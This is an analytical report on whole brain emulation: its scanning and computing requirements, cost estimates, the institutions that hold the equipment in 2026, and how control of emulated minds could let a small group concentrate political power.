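# Control of Brain Scanning and Computing Infrastructure as a Route to Concentrated Power

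## What brain emulation is and why control of it could bring power

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for making a working copy of a person's brain on a computer. A machine would record the brain's structure in fine detail, and software would then reproduce the brain's workings closely enough for the copy to think and act as the person would. Nobody has yet emulated the brain of a human, or even a mouse, and scientists don't know whether it can be done. If it can, a human mind could be stored as a file, and whoever held that file and the machines that run it would have a kind of control over people that no employer or government has had before.

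Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation reproduces a system's outward behavior, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of that behavior. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of twenty years of work, keeps the same distinction. A program that emulates an old games console copies the logic of the console's chips, so it can run games its programmer never tried. An emulated brain should likewise respond to untested situations as the original person would. A large language model can finish a sentence the way a person might, but its architecture is quite unlike a brain's.

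### Scan, software and computers

One of the three inputs an emulation needs is a scan, the stored record of one brain's structure and molecular state. Present methods work only on dead tissue. Technicians preserve the brain chemically, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph each slice under a microscope. Computers then trace every neuron (nerve cell) through the stack of images. The person scanned, called the template, would therefore die before or during the process.

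The emulation software models how neurons respond to signals from their neighbours and how the connections between them (synapses) change with experience. Much of the model should be the same for every human brain, so a developer who gets it right for one scan could reuse it for others.

The computers store and run the model, along with a virtual body and surroundings. The virtual body and surroundings matter because people deprived of sensation or movement in experiments lose some of their ability to think and perceive within days. The operator is the person or organization with practical control of the computers.

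Sandberg and Bostrom argue that emulating a brain requires little understanding of how it produces thought, but does require a complete inventory of its parts and the local rules by which each part affects the next. This approach works only if the details below some level don't matter, just as a programmer can ignore the electric currents in a chip. In an informal poll, most people at the Oxford workshop put that level somewhere between networks of neurons that either fire or stay silent and the chemistry inside each cell, but nobody has settled the question since.

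### What an operator could do with one engineer

Ana, a hypothetical engineer who has spent twenty years keeping a national electricity grid running, agrees to a brain scan. The operator starts one copy, meaning one running instance of her emulation, which remembers Ana's childhood, her training and the morning of the scan. The operator can then start five hundred more. Each starts with the same twenty years of experience and is convinced that she is Ana, but their lives diverge from then on.

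The operator can pause a copy and restart her three months later, and for her no time will have passed. With enough computing power, the operator could also run her faster than a living brain, though Sandberg and Bostrom expected early emulations to run slower than one if computing power was the limiting factor.

An operator who saves an emulation's state can start any number of working days from it. Suppose the operator saves Ana on a Tuesday morning, when she is rested and in a good mood. If a copy learns at noon that her work will cut the power to a city because of how it voted, and she protests, the operator can reset her by stopping her and starting again from Tuesday morning. The new copy won't remember the protest, and the operator can use what the earlier copy objected to as a guide to what to hide from her.

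Ana would have trouble checking any of this. In the design Sandberg and Bostrom sketch, one program generates everything the emulated person sees and hears, and another allocates her computing time and makes backups. Both run on the operator's machines.

Editing a copy is harder than making or deleting one. Copying Ana takes no understanding of how her brain works, which is the method's appeal, and deleting a copy takes no skill and leaves no body. But changing her loyalties would mean knowing which of her trillions of synapses to alter, so an operator might be able to copy people long before being able to edit them.

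### From owning the machines to ruling without consent

The argument that this could concentrate political power runs in four steps:

1. A small group gains control of the scanners, the emulation software and the computers.
2. Since emulated minds can run nowhere else, that group decides who becomes a template, how many copies run, what they learn about the world and when they stop.
3. Copies take over work for which a ruler now depends on other people, such as administration, engineering and policing, so the group needs fewer willing humans.
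4. The people who could once have stopped the group by refusing to work, obey or fight lose that hold over it, and it can keep power without their consent.

Each step can fail. Rivals may build or steal the same equipment, and then no single group decides which minds run. Courts may give copies rights that the operator must respect. A copy may cost far more to run than a living expert costs to hire, and even a cheap copy needs a robot or an obedient human to do anything physical.

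One weak point in the argument is that the copy herself may refuse to cooperate. Ana's emulation is valuable because it has her judgement, which includes her conscience. A ruler who replaces five hundred reluctant engineers with five hundred copies of one reluctant engineer gains nothing unless resets, deception or a careful choice of whom to copy remove the reluctance. The argument therefore needs emulations that are faithful enough to do skilled work but easier to control than the people they replace. Owning the machines makes that combination possible but doesn't guarantee it.

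### Worms, flies and a rough human brain

The science is a long way from Ana. *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, has some 300 neurons, and biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986. Computer models now reproduce some of the worm's basic behaviours in a virtual body, but no one has built a working emulation of it. Schons (2026), in *Building Brains on a Computer*, attributes this to a shortage of data. A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but scientists have to record neurons in living animals to find out how each one responds. The best worm recordings cover about half the neurons, for a few minutes, in an animal that cannot move. Current tracking software cannot keep up with a crawling worm's twists.

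Research on fruit flies has progressed further. In 2024 a group at Berkeley built a model of all of the roughly 140,000 neurons in the adult fly brain, treating each as a simple unit that adds up its inputs and fires when they pass a threshold. When they sent simulated sugar signals to the taste neurons, activity spread through the network in patterns that matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. However, they had silenced most of the virtual brain so that it would not interfere, and the model could not learn, fly or court.

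In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems connected this model to a physics simulation of a fly's body. Its chief executive called the result an upload in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026) and put its "behavior accuracy" at 91%. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (Eon Systems, 2026), is much more modest. Every 15 milliseconds, events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons in the model, and the system reads a few of the neurons that carry commands from brain to body. It then moves the legs using controllers that other researchers had already trained to walk like a fly. Learning, hunger and hormones are largely missing, and the team set some of the links between brain and body by hand.

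*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a reply in the newsletter Preserving Hope, objects that a three-line script (groom if dusty, eat if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video. The objection seems right, and it also undercuts the 91% figure, because realistic movement is weak evidence that the brain model works if the movements come ready-made.

Eon's fly lacked a nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, which turns commands into leg movements. On 3 September 2026 an international consortium published the wiring of a male fly's entire central nervous system, including the cord. Reconstructing its 166,700 neurons took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). Anyone can download the data. In *A connectomics milestone*, Google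 researchers Januszewski and Jain (2026) call it the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. They expect a fully checked map of the larval zebrafish brain next, along with a map of part of a mouse brain, and say modelling the human brain is still out of reach. The mouse brain has 70 million neurons, and scientists have modelled only pieces of it, such as a column of about 50,000 neurons in the visual cortex.

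One simulation has as many neurons as a human brain. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) describes how a group at Fudan University in Shanghai built it, though Schons dates it to 2024. The team ran 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,012 graphics processors. One second of brain time took 65 to 119 seconds to compute, depending on how often the neurons fired, so the usual figure of 1/120 of real speed is the slowest case.

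The wiring is an informed guess. The researchers scanned one of the paper's authors with MRI, distributed the simulated neurons in proportion to grey matter, and estimated from the scan how likely any two small regions were to connect. Each neuron received roughly 600 connections on average, perhaps a fifth to a tenth of the real number, and none of the connections changed with experience. The team then tuned the network until its simulated blood-oxygen signals matched the author's. The average correlation was 0.93 at rest and 0.53 while the author looked at pictures. Blood-oxygen signals average over enormous numbers of neurons, and very different wirings could give the same average, so even the 0.93 correlation is weak evidence that the network resembles that author's brain in detail. The project did show that existing computers can handle a network with this many neurons.

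The phrase "digital twin" can be misread in the same way. Stanford announced a project under that name in November 2026. The plan is to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). Such a model might predict brain signals very well, but it would contain no neuron-by-neuron record of anyone, so an operator could not run it as a person.

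### When it might arrive, and whether AI comes first

Sandberg and Bostrom judged in 2008 that human brain emulation should be possible before mid-century if models of neurons' electrical behaviour turn out to be detailed enough. They based their dates on trends in computing, which has since become less of an obstacle than biology. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), the short summary of the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues, identifies a lack of experimental data as the main barrier.

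Schons, who led that survey, forecasts that someone could successfully emulate the brain of an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly or a young fish, in three to eight years. If that succeeds, a convincing mouse model might follow in the 2030s and a first human one by the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. These estimates are very uncertain. Schons allows for ten times the cost and a further 20 to 50 years for the human model, which extends the range to the 2090s.

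Schons expects the first models to be generic, with no particular person's memories or personality, because researchers will have to pool data from many brains to fill the gaps in each. That forecast therefore doesn't cover an emulation of Ana. Sandberg and Bostrom treat generic and individual emulation as separate achievements: a "species generic" emulation behaves and learns as humans in general do, while an individual one keeps most of the memories and skills of the brain it came from. The full argument about power needs individual emulation, and no one has a credible date for that. A generic emulation would not have twenty years' experience on the electricity grid, so someone would have to educate it first, and a ruler could not pick it for its known loyalty.

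Many people who follow both fields expect advanced AI well before then. Companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI. Basic neuroscience has received about half a billion dollars a year worldwide over the past two decades, by the survey's estimate, and fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation. AI developers also don't need to copy a brain's structure. If AI systems can already do the grid engineer's job at a fraction of the price, a would-be ruler has little reason to copy Ana, and control of AI becomes the more pressing worry.

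Emulation could still matter if governments halted the development of advanced AI because they judged it too dangerous. A ban on training AI systems might not cover scanned brains. Emulation would then be the remaining way to mass-produce skilled minds, and its slow development would be less of a handicap.

Or AI might speed up emulation. Google's PATHFINDER system, which traces neurons through images, already cuts human checking by a factor of about 80. Schons doubts that the whole process will speed up as much, because tissue has to soak, swell and set, and chemistry limits how fast that can happen. Still, if AI took over the analysis and the design of experiments, decades of work could shrink to a few years. The AI's owners would then probably also be the first to own emulations. By that point they would have little need for copies of ordinary workers, but they might want copies of particular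 people, such as an official whose authority the law recognises, or a leader who trusts nobody else and wants many copies of themselves working at once.

How much money affects the outcome depends on which input matures last. Sandberg and Bostrom reasoned that if the final obstacle is knowledge, such as how to interpret a scan or model a neuron, a breakthrough could come suddenly, and a fairly small project with modest computers might move quickly from emulating simple animals to emulating humans. If the final obstacle is computing power or the volume of tissue to scan, progress will depend on investment, and governments and large companies will have much more influence over when emulation arrives. Schons's figure of tens of billions of dollars suggests that the largest spenders have the advantage. But how neurons change as a person learns is still poorly understood, and a large budget does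 not guarantee finding out.

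## Scanning capacity and who can be emulated

Before an operator can start five hundred copies of Ana, someone has to scan her brain. This would be more like running a factory for a year than giving a patient an MRI. The price of a scanning facility determines how many organizations could own one, and the owners decide whose brains to scan.

### From a brain to a wiring diagram

As the template dies, technicians pump preservative chemicals through the brain to hold its structure in place, then take it out of the skull. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, the full version of a survey by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), describes the next step, in which a vibrating blade cuts the brain into slabs about a millimetre thick. Cutting gets harder as brains get bigger.

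In electron microscopy, the established method, technicians stain the tissue with heavy metals such as osmium to make cell membranes visible. They then cut it again, into sections 30 to 50 nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). The thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, are only about 50 nanometres wide, so thicker sections could hide where a fibre goes. The grey images show shape but very little chemistry. They don't show which receptor proteins are at a synapse, and those proteins help determine how strongly one neuron affects the next.

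Expansion microscopy instead enlarges the tissue by soaking it in a gel that swells in water and stretches it, commonly by 4 to 16 times in each direction. A light microscope normally can't separate details closer than about 250 nanometres, but after enough swelling it can pick out single synapses. Fluorescent antibodies can also mark particular proteins, and researchers have marked more than 20 in one sample so far. One protocol takes four to five days from preservation to final image. A whole human brain expanded 16 times in each direction would fill about five cubic metres.

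The microscopes record the tissue as voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels. Software lines up the images and follows each fibre from one image to the next. An axon one millimetre long runs through 50,000 images if each covers 20 nanometres of depth, so even a rare mistake can ruin the tracing. The software sometimes splits one neuron into several or merges two, and people have to find and correct these errors. In the largest piece of human brain imaged in this detail, about a cubic millimetre, experts spent more than three and a half hours on each neuron they checked. They had checked 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells in the first release.

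No known method can scan a living person's brain in enough detail to emulate it. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can show individual cells only to a depth of 1 to 1.5 millimetres. MRI covers the whole brain but is too coarse to show single neurons. Electrodes can record from a few thousand neurons at best, and inserting them damages tissue. X-rays pass through several millimetres of tissue without slicing, but the dose needed to show synapses is so damaging that researchers freeze their samples or set them in radiation-resistant resin.

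A project therefore gets one attempt at each person. If staff lose a section, or learn a year later that they should have stained for another protein, they can't recover the missing data. A careful project would practise on many mice before it accepted a human template.

### What a scan would cost

The fastest electron microscopes scan a sample with 91 beams at once. In continuous use they record 100 to 200 million voxels a second, a small fraction of their peak speed. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that twenty of them, running at the upper end of that range, would need about four years to image a mouse brain, or 80 microscope-years. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger, so imaging one would take roughly 190,000 microscope-years.

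Expansion microscopy would be even slower with an ordinary laboratory microscope. LICONN, one such method, used one to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain in 6.5 hours. At that rate, one microscope would need about 900,000 years to image a human brain. Most of the delay comes from the microscope, and a faster design called ExA-SPIM, which lights up a thin sheet of tissue at a time, records voxels 56 times as quickly. If engineers could combine that speed with LICONN's tissue preparation, about 16,000 microscopes could image a human brain in a year.

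| Estimate for a human brain | Cost | What the money buys |
|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy, 190,000 microscope-years | On the order of $100 billion | Microscopes and their maintenance |
| Optimised expansion microscopy, 16,000 microscope-years | About $3–4 billion | Microscopes only |
| Schons, first connectome (wiring diagram) | About $100 billion | The whole process, at today's equipment prices |
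| Schons, each later connectome | Tens of billions | Tissue processing, storage and computing |
| Schons, first emulation | Tens of billions | A working model by the late 2040s |

The electron microscopy figure is very uncertain. One advanced instrument costs between $0.5 million and $10 million, and maintaining it for three to five years costs about as much again. If each instrument lasts five years, a scan would use up 38,000 of them, at a cost of $38 billion to $770 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues also estimate that running one costs $1,000 to $5,000 an hour, and at those rates a scan would cost more than $1 trillion. Today's hourly rates probably include staff and idle time that a dedicated plant could cut.

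The cost estimate for expansion microscopy is low because it assumes a machine that nobody has built. ExA-SPIM's resolution is far too coarse for tracing every neuron, and the better lens now in development should bring it close to what is needed, but perhaps not all the way. The estimate also assumes that the microscopes never stop. If they averaged a third of their top speed, the plant would need 48,000 of them. Extra rounds of staining would multiply the imaging further. The estimate also leaves out labour. If each cubic millimetre needed an hour and a half of handling, which is only a guess, the plant would employ about a thousand technicians for the year.

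Schons's budget for the first emulation is smaller than the estimated price of the first connectome, even though an emulation needs a connectome and more. Schons got the connectome figure by multiplying an estimate for the mouse by 1,000, using current prices for microscopes and storage. The emulation budget is an admittedly optimistic guess about the 2040s, when equipment may be much cheaper. The multiplier is also low. It roughly matches the ratio of human to mouse neurons, but imaging costs depend on brain volume, and the volume ratio is more than twice as large.

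The lowest estimate in the range comes from Robert McIntyre of Nectome, a brain-preservation company, who thinks a project could scan every synapse in a human brain within a year for under $100 million (Foresight Institute, *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop*, 2023). That seems far too low. Even after 128-fold compression, the images would fill at least 16 exabytes (16 million terabytes), and at $10 a terabyte the disks alone would cost $160 million. The project could delete images once software had traced them, but Zanichelli and colleagues expect early projects to keep the raw data because nobody yet knows which details an emulation needs.

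All the low estimates also rely on software to check its own tracing. At three and a half hours per neuron, checking 86 billion neurons by hand would take 300 billion hours. Google's PATHFINDER would cut this roughly 80-fold, which still leaves a year's work for about two million people. Schons cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust report that put imaging a mouse brain at $200–300 million and checking it at $7–21 billion. Many experts now expect software to take over nearly all of the checking soon, and given how fast AI is improving, they are probably right. If so, microscopes and tissue handling will make up most of the cost of a scan.

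### Why a few scans could be enough

One scan can supply any number of copies, so scanning capacity limits which people can be emulated, and computing power limits how many emulations can run at once. A plant that scanned one brain a year would have only twenty templates after twenty years, but if one came from a skilled control room worker, whoever ran the plant could put copies of that person in every control room in the country. A ruler who wanted to replace a workforce might need just one good scan for each kind of job.

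Limited scanning capacity therefore does little to prevent the concentration of power, and may add to it. If only twenty people have ever been scanned, whoever managed the queue determined which skills, temperaments and political convictions emulated people have. An opposition party or a neighbouring country whose own experts had not been scanned would have to rent copies of other people's experts. And if people came to see emulation as a way to survive death, dying patients and their families would have a strong reason to stay on good terms with the operator who assigned places in the queue.

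Scanning kills the person scanned, which limits whom an operator can emulate. A healthy 45-year-old with children is likely to refuse. Most volunteers would be old or terminally ill, so the operator might have to settle for retired engineers. A ruler could force people to be scanned, but scanning a minister or general would kill them and leave the ruler dependent on a copy with good reason to be angry.

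### Would one plant dominate?

Economists call an industry a natural monopoly when one supplier can meet all the demand more cheaply than two or more could. Suppose setting up a scanning business costs F and each scan adds c. One firm that makes n scans pays F + nc, while two firms that split the work pay 2F + nc, because both have to set up. Schons's figures fit an F of about $70 billion and a c of about $30 billion. At those values, two scans would cost $130 billion with one firm and $200 billion with two. For fifty scans, a second firm would raise the total cost by only about 4%.

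On these numbers, scanning is a natural monopoly while demand is low, and demand could stay low for a long time because a company that can rent copies of Ana has little reason to pay for a scan of a slightly worse grid engineer. So even if several plants compete on price, the owner of the best scan in each trade might take most of the business.

However, the calculation treats set-up as a one-off expense, and microscopes wear out. An electron microscopy plant with 38,000 microscopes would take five years to scan one brain and would then need to replace them, so the second brain would cost nearly as much as the first. An expansion microscopy plant with 16,000 microscopes could scan five brains before they wore out, at $600–800 million of equipment per brain, but a rival with a plant of the same size would pay the same. A rival could also start with 3,200 microscopes and finish one brain in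 five years, for $560–800 million, because technicians process the tissue in separate blocks.

Research is the part of a scanning project that has to be paid for only once. The first project must find out which molecules to record, make the gels work on human tissue, train the tracing software, practise on mice and develop the neuron model. Later projects could skip much of this expense if the first one published its methods, but would have to repeat the work if it kept them secret. Scanning is therefore unlikely to be a natural monopoly like a city's water pipes, but secrecy could make it behave like one for some years.

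Price matters more than market structure here. At $100 billion per brain, only a few governments and the largest companies could take part, and they could monitor one another fairly easily. Dozens could take part at $4 billion.

### Where someone could take control

Multi-beam electron microscopes would be relatively easy for a government to control through licensing or export bans, because few exist, they cost millions, and only a handful of facilities have several high-throughput machines. The microscopes used for expanded tissue would be much harder to restrict, since they consist mainly of lasers, cameras and moving stages that many laboratories already buy. An order for 16,000 of these microscopes would still be difficult to hide.

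The gels are simple and similar to the absorbent material in nappies, but some of the biological reagents are more complex. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organization, uses viruses to carry genes into living neurons, so that each neuron makes its own combination of marker proteins. Software can then match two fragments of one neuron even where the tissue between them is missing. Doctors would have to give a human template this gene therapy well before death. One of the better viruses that can reach the brain from the bloodstream gets into only 5–20% of brain cells. If the markers were essential, whoever controlled the gene therapy would also control scanning, and nobody who had already died could become a template.

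The owner of tracing software could block people who have their own microscopes from tracing the brains they scan. Processing the human sample took thousands of Google's own AI chips, and a company with that software and computing power could refuse customers or keep copies of the data they send. Rival laboratories have published their own tracing methods, which weakens this control for now.

A plant also needs people who know how to make the process work. In late 2026, E11 Bio's *Careers* page listed openings for scientists to improve its gels and for someone to keep petabytes of images moving from microscope to finished map. Schons argues that such skills take years of hands-on work to acquire. While that remains true, staff who object to a scan can slow it or walk out. Automation would remove that check.

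Fixed brain tissue can be stored, so an organization could collect preserved brains now and scan them when the price falls. A hospital, brain bank or preservation company might therefore decide who is available to emulate without owning a microscope. A custodian who let a brain thaw or decay before it was scanned would permanently end that person's chance of emulation.

After the scan, custody of the file matters more than any of this. An operator who holds Ana's scan can keep starting copies of her after the plant has closed and its staff have left. A government that seized the microscopes then would prevent new scans but would not take away the existing ones. Zanichelli and colleagues expect a human connectome to take up between one petabyte and 100 exabytes, depending on compression. Many modest data centres can hold a petabyte, so a well-compressed scan would be fairly easy to move or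 steal. Regardless of who legally owns the file, the custodian could also refuse to give it to Ana's family or a court, or could delete the only copy.

### Who runs the equipment in 2026

No facility today could scan a human brain at this level of detail, and the largest projects are working on small parts of a mouse brain. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) started its BRAIN CONNECTS programme in 2023 with $150 million for eleven projects over five years. For one of these, the Allen Institute in Seattle plans to image up to 10 cubic millimetres, or 2–3% of a mouse brain, with two 91-beam microscopes. Imaging the whole mouse brain in the same time would take 40 to 50 such microscopes. NIH RePORTER's *BRAIN CONNECTS* entry shows that the institute received $5.6 million for this project in the 2024 financial year. A $33 million project led by Harvard, with Google among its partners,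 was affected by changes in NIH's priorities in 2025 and seems to be continuing without NIH support.

In May 2026, NIH issued a new call for proposals, *BRAIN Initiative Connectivity across Scales (BRAIN CONNECTS)*, with about $10 million for its first year. It seeks proposals for technology that can map a mouse brain synapse by synapse, but for humans only the fibres between regions. So this public programme does not aim to build what emulating Ana would need, although much of the mouse equipment would also be useful for that. The call also excludes projects that pass NIH money to foreign partners, which may lead other countries to build their own facilities.

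Other American projects have different owners. The National Science Foundation is paying for a $19 million national observatory at the University of Vermont, according to Flavin's *UVM receives $19M grant to build a national neuroscience observatory* (2026). Its leader, Davi Bock, ran the laboratory that took 21 million images for the fruit fly connectome. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) describes a plan to open the technique to researchers across biology. Google mostly contributes software and computing to other people's microscopy. It has spent five years working with Harvard and Janelia, a privately funded research campus in Virginia, to record and map the brain of one larval zebrafish. Schons puts the cost at more than $10 million.

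In China, the HUST-Suzhou Institute for Brainsmatics runs automated machines that image whole mouse brains in enough detail to show cells and long fibres but not synapses. The most ambitious human project is SYNAPSE, a collaboration of about ten X-ray facilities around the Asia-Pacific region, which intends to map an entire human brain at a resolution of 300 nanometres. That is too coarse to show individual synapses, and the project's published plans don't include a finer scan. But its members are already learning how to move a whole human brain through many laboratories in several countries, experience that a shared scanning project would need.

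Much brain-scanning work is open. NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience* explains that anyone can explore a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex through a public website, and NIH expects the projects it funds to share their data. Recordings of brain activity are much less open. Experts told Zanichelli and colleagues that less than 5% of them are publicly available. Sharing methods makes a scanning monopoly less likely, because rivals can copy what works. Sharing human scans would be disastrous, because anyone with enough computers could download a person's scan and run an emulation of that person. A project that published its methods would still have to restrict access to its human scans, and someone would have to control that access.

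## Computing power, software and the number of copies

An operator who holds Ana's scan still needs emulation software and computers to run it. A company with a tenth of the world's AI chips might be able to run anywhere from a few copies of her to a few million, depending mainly on how much of the brain's detail each copy has to simulate.

### What the computers store and calculate

For each neuron, the model stores the voltage across its membrane and the state of the channels that let current through. Detailed models divide the cell into compartments, because the voltage far out on a branch can differ from that in the cell body. For each synapse, the model stores which neuron it leads to, how strong it is, and how much recent use has temporarily weakened or strengthened it.

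The software advances simulated time in steps, typically of a tenth of a millisecond. At each step it updates every voltage and finds the neurons that have crossed their firing threshold. It then sends a signal, called a spike, from each of these neurons to the thousands it connects to, and adjusts the synapses.

Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates of the arithmetic this takes ran from 10^15 to 10^30 operations a second (FLOP/s), depending on how much biology the model includes. Zanichelli and colleagues work through two cases in the lower part of that range. The more detailed one gives each neuron five compartments and lets synapses tire and recover over a few seconds. For a human brain at normal speed it needs about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s:

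- Synapses: 170 trillion × 8 operations × 10,000 steps a second ≈ 1.36 × 10^19
- Neurons: 86 billion × 345 operations × 10,000 steps a second ≈ 0.03 × 10^19

Memory is the harder problem. At 16 bytes per synapse, the model fills 2.7 petabytes. An Nvidia H100, the AI chip that analysts use as a unit of computing capacity, has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so holding the model takes 34,000 of them. The software can't leave most of the model on disk, because a spike may require data for any synapse within a fraction of a millisecond. Chip makers have also improved memory much more slowly than arithmetic speed. Between Japan's Earth Simulator in 2004 and today's El Capitan in California, peak arithmetic speed rose about 42,400-fold and memory only 540-fold. Two copies of this model would fill El Capitan's 5.4 petabytes.

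A simulation from September 2026 shows how little a computer's arithmetic speed matters for simulating a brain. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of 86 billion simple neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. It sustained 24 petaflops, about 1% of those nodes' peak. Much of the difficulty lies in sending data between processors. The average message was 357 bytes, while the network works best with packets of several thousand bytes, and each process had to reach about 19,000 others.

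The team saved memory by drawing the wiring at random, within limits set by MRI data. The software could then regenerate a synapse from a formula whenever a spike arrived, instead of storing it. In a test on part of the brain, this and a more compact index cut memory use by 78%. But Ana's synapses record what has happened to her, so no formula can regenerate them and her operator has to store them all.

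### What one copy would cost to run

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), a memo on the forum LessWrong, converts these requirements into numbers of chips and costs in dollars. Its author says that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, mostly wrote the appendices, which contain the derivation, so the steps need checking.

The memo starts with the same 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, but only on dense blocks of numbers like those in AI models. A brain's connections are too sparse for that, so the memo uses the chip's rate for ordinary arithmetic, 6.7 × 10^13, which gives 209,000 chips per copy. Zanichelli and colleagues used the higher rate, which gives 14,000, but the memo's correction seems right. Memory traffic raises the requirement further, to the equivalent of 400,000 to 1,000,000 chips per copy if the software reads every synapse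 at every step.

The largest saving in computation comes from updating a synapse only when a spike reaches it. Neurons fire perhaps one to five times a second on average, so no spike has arrived in well over 99% of the updates made by the simple step-by-step method. Between spikes, a synapse's state decays along a known curve, so the software can calculate the change over the whole interval at once. This takes about 100 operations per spike, compared with 80,000 per second for the step-by-step method. The neurons still need constant updating, so the memo assumes that total arithmetic falls only 10- to 50-fold. Zanichelli and colleagues expect a reduction of a couple of orders of magnitude or more.

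The memory requirement doesn't shrink in the same way, because an idle synapse takes up as much space as a busy one. It even grows, because the survey's model leaves out the long-term learning an emulation needs to form new memories, and adding it roughly doubles the data per synapse. Storing some numbers at lower precision brings the total back to 3.5 petabytes, which would fill the memory of about 40,000 H100s. The memo's central case of 20,000 chips and its optimistic case of 10,000 also assume that the weakest synapses are deleted. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, the central case costs $40,000 an hour.

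The starting figures agree with the survey, whose online summary gives about 10^19 FLOP/s and one to three petabytes for a human brain. The later steps are less secure:

- The synapse count is uncertain. The survey's authors list the human total as still to be determined. With Feng and colleagues' 100 trillion in place of 170 trillion, every memory estimate falls by about 40%.
- Nobody has tested the deletion of synapses in a detailed brain model. The central case drops more than 40% of the synaptic data, and in an emulation of a particular person some of that may be memories. The remaining two petabytes would also fill 25,000 chips, which the memo rounds down to 20,000.
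- The memo counts the gain from lower precision twice when it works out the arithmetic. The correct figure is about 9,000 chips, not 5,000. Memory still decides the size of the fleet, but less of its arithmetic capacity is spare.
- The model may be too simple. It has no glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells) and none of the chemicals that alter the behaviour of whole regions. If neurons turned out to need 500 compartments, the neurons alone would occupy some 230,000 chips.

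A reasonable middle estimate is 20,000 chips per copy, though it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. At that size, running one copy continuously would cost $350 million a year, many times the price of a living engineer or an AI system. OpenAI's computers drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 for the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s. At the same rate, one copy would draw 22 megawatts, compared with about 20 watts for a living brain.

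An operator could reduce computing costs by pausing Ana outside working hours and giving her chips to someone else. An operator who restarted her every day from the same saved state, recorded one morning when she was rested, would also avoid paying to run her while she slept.

### A committee or an army

The number of copies an owner can run is:

copies = (total chips × owner's share) ÷ (chips per copy × speed)

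Chips per copy means the number needed at normal human speed, and speed is how many times faster than that the copy runs. Suppose the world has 40 million H100-equivalents and one owner controls 10% of them. That owner has 4 million chips, and at normal speed the estimates above give:

| Assumption about a copy | Chips per copy | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| Software reads every synapse at every step | 400,000–1,000,000 | 4–10 |
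| Updates on spikes only, no synapses deleted | 40,000 | 100 |
| Central case, some synapses deleted | 20,000 | 200 |
| Optimistic case, most synapses deleted | 10,000 | 400 |
| Brain's useful work only | 1 | 4 million |

The total of 40 million comes from the AI 2027 forecast, and sales data support it. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025 and about 16 million were running. If quarterly sales kept growing at their recent rate of 2.5 times a year, the total sold would reach about 53 million by the end of 2026, and about 42 million of those would be running, assuming installation takes a quarter. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports shares from Epoch that imply about 44 million as early as July, although that count may include sites still under construction.

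The last row of the table is based on Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report on the brain's computing power. Its central estimate was that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough to do what the brain does, without reproducing how the brain's cells do it. One H100 can reach that speed on some kinds of arithmetic.

However, a copy on one chip could not be an emulation in the sense used so far. The memo estimates that a synapse holds about 100 bits of information, but an H100 has less than a hundredth of a bit of memory for each of 170 trillion synapses. One chip could hold only a much smaller network trained to respond as Ana does, which is a simulation of her. Engineers already compress large AI models this way, using a method called distillation. The memo says this would probably work for a person's next few seconds of behaviour, but expresses much less confidence that it could capture how someone's beliefs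 and memories develop over months.

This uncertainty matters because the number of copies determines what kind of power emulation gives. Two hundred copies of trusted people could fill the top posts of a government, as ministers, their deputies, and the senior staff of a central bank and a security service. They could not patrol a city or run a country's power stations, so the ruler would still depend on the people below them. Four million copies would be about twice the personnel of the largest standing army, and enough to fill every important office job in a large country.

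An operator might also be able to use the full emulation of Ana to make cheaper imitations of her. Distilling her would mean running the emulation for a long time to produce training data. A year of her life at normal speed costs $350 million in the central case, which a government could easily afford, and each imitation would then need only one chip. If distillation preserves her skill at the job, the high cost of the first copies would not protect people for long. The operator would also benefit if the imitation lost some of Ana's scruples.

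A copy that needs more chips is also harder to hide. Twenty thousand chips fill a large building and use as much power as a town, while a copy that needs only one chip could run unnoticed on stolen computing time.

### How fast a copy could think

According to the memo, copies are likely to run at up to about five times human speed. At that speed, the computers have 20 microseconds to finish each step, and updating the neurons takes 11 of them. At ten times human speed, they would have only 10 microseconds per step, which is too short even to update the neurons.

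Five times human speed looks too high on the memo's own figures. At one spike per neuron per second, the software has to read and rewrite about 64 bytes per synapse every second, which totals 11 petabytes a second, or about 6 in the central case. Because those bytes are scattered through memory, chips reach only 10–30% of their rated speed. Twenty thousand H100s could then run the model at between one and three times human speed. Nobody has come close to that with a model of this size, and even the Fudan group's far simpler network ran much slower than real time.

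In the formula, the computing power a copy needs rises in proportion to its speed, so a copy running at ten times human speed counts as ten copies. But when memory limits the number of copies, the arithmetic units are partly idle, and the copies can run somewhat faster without more hardware. The owner's 200 copies might then do the work of 400 or more people on the same chips.

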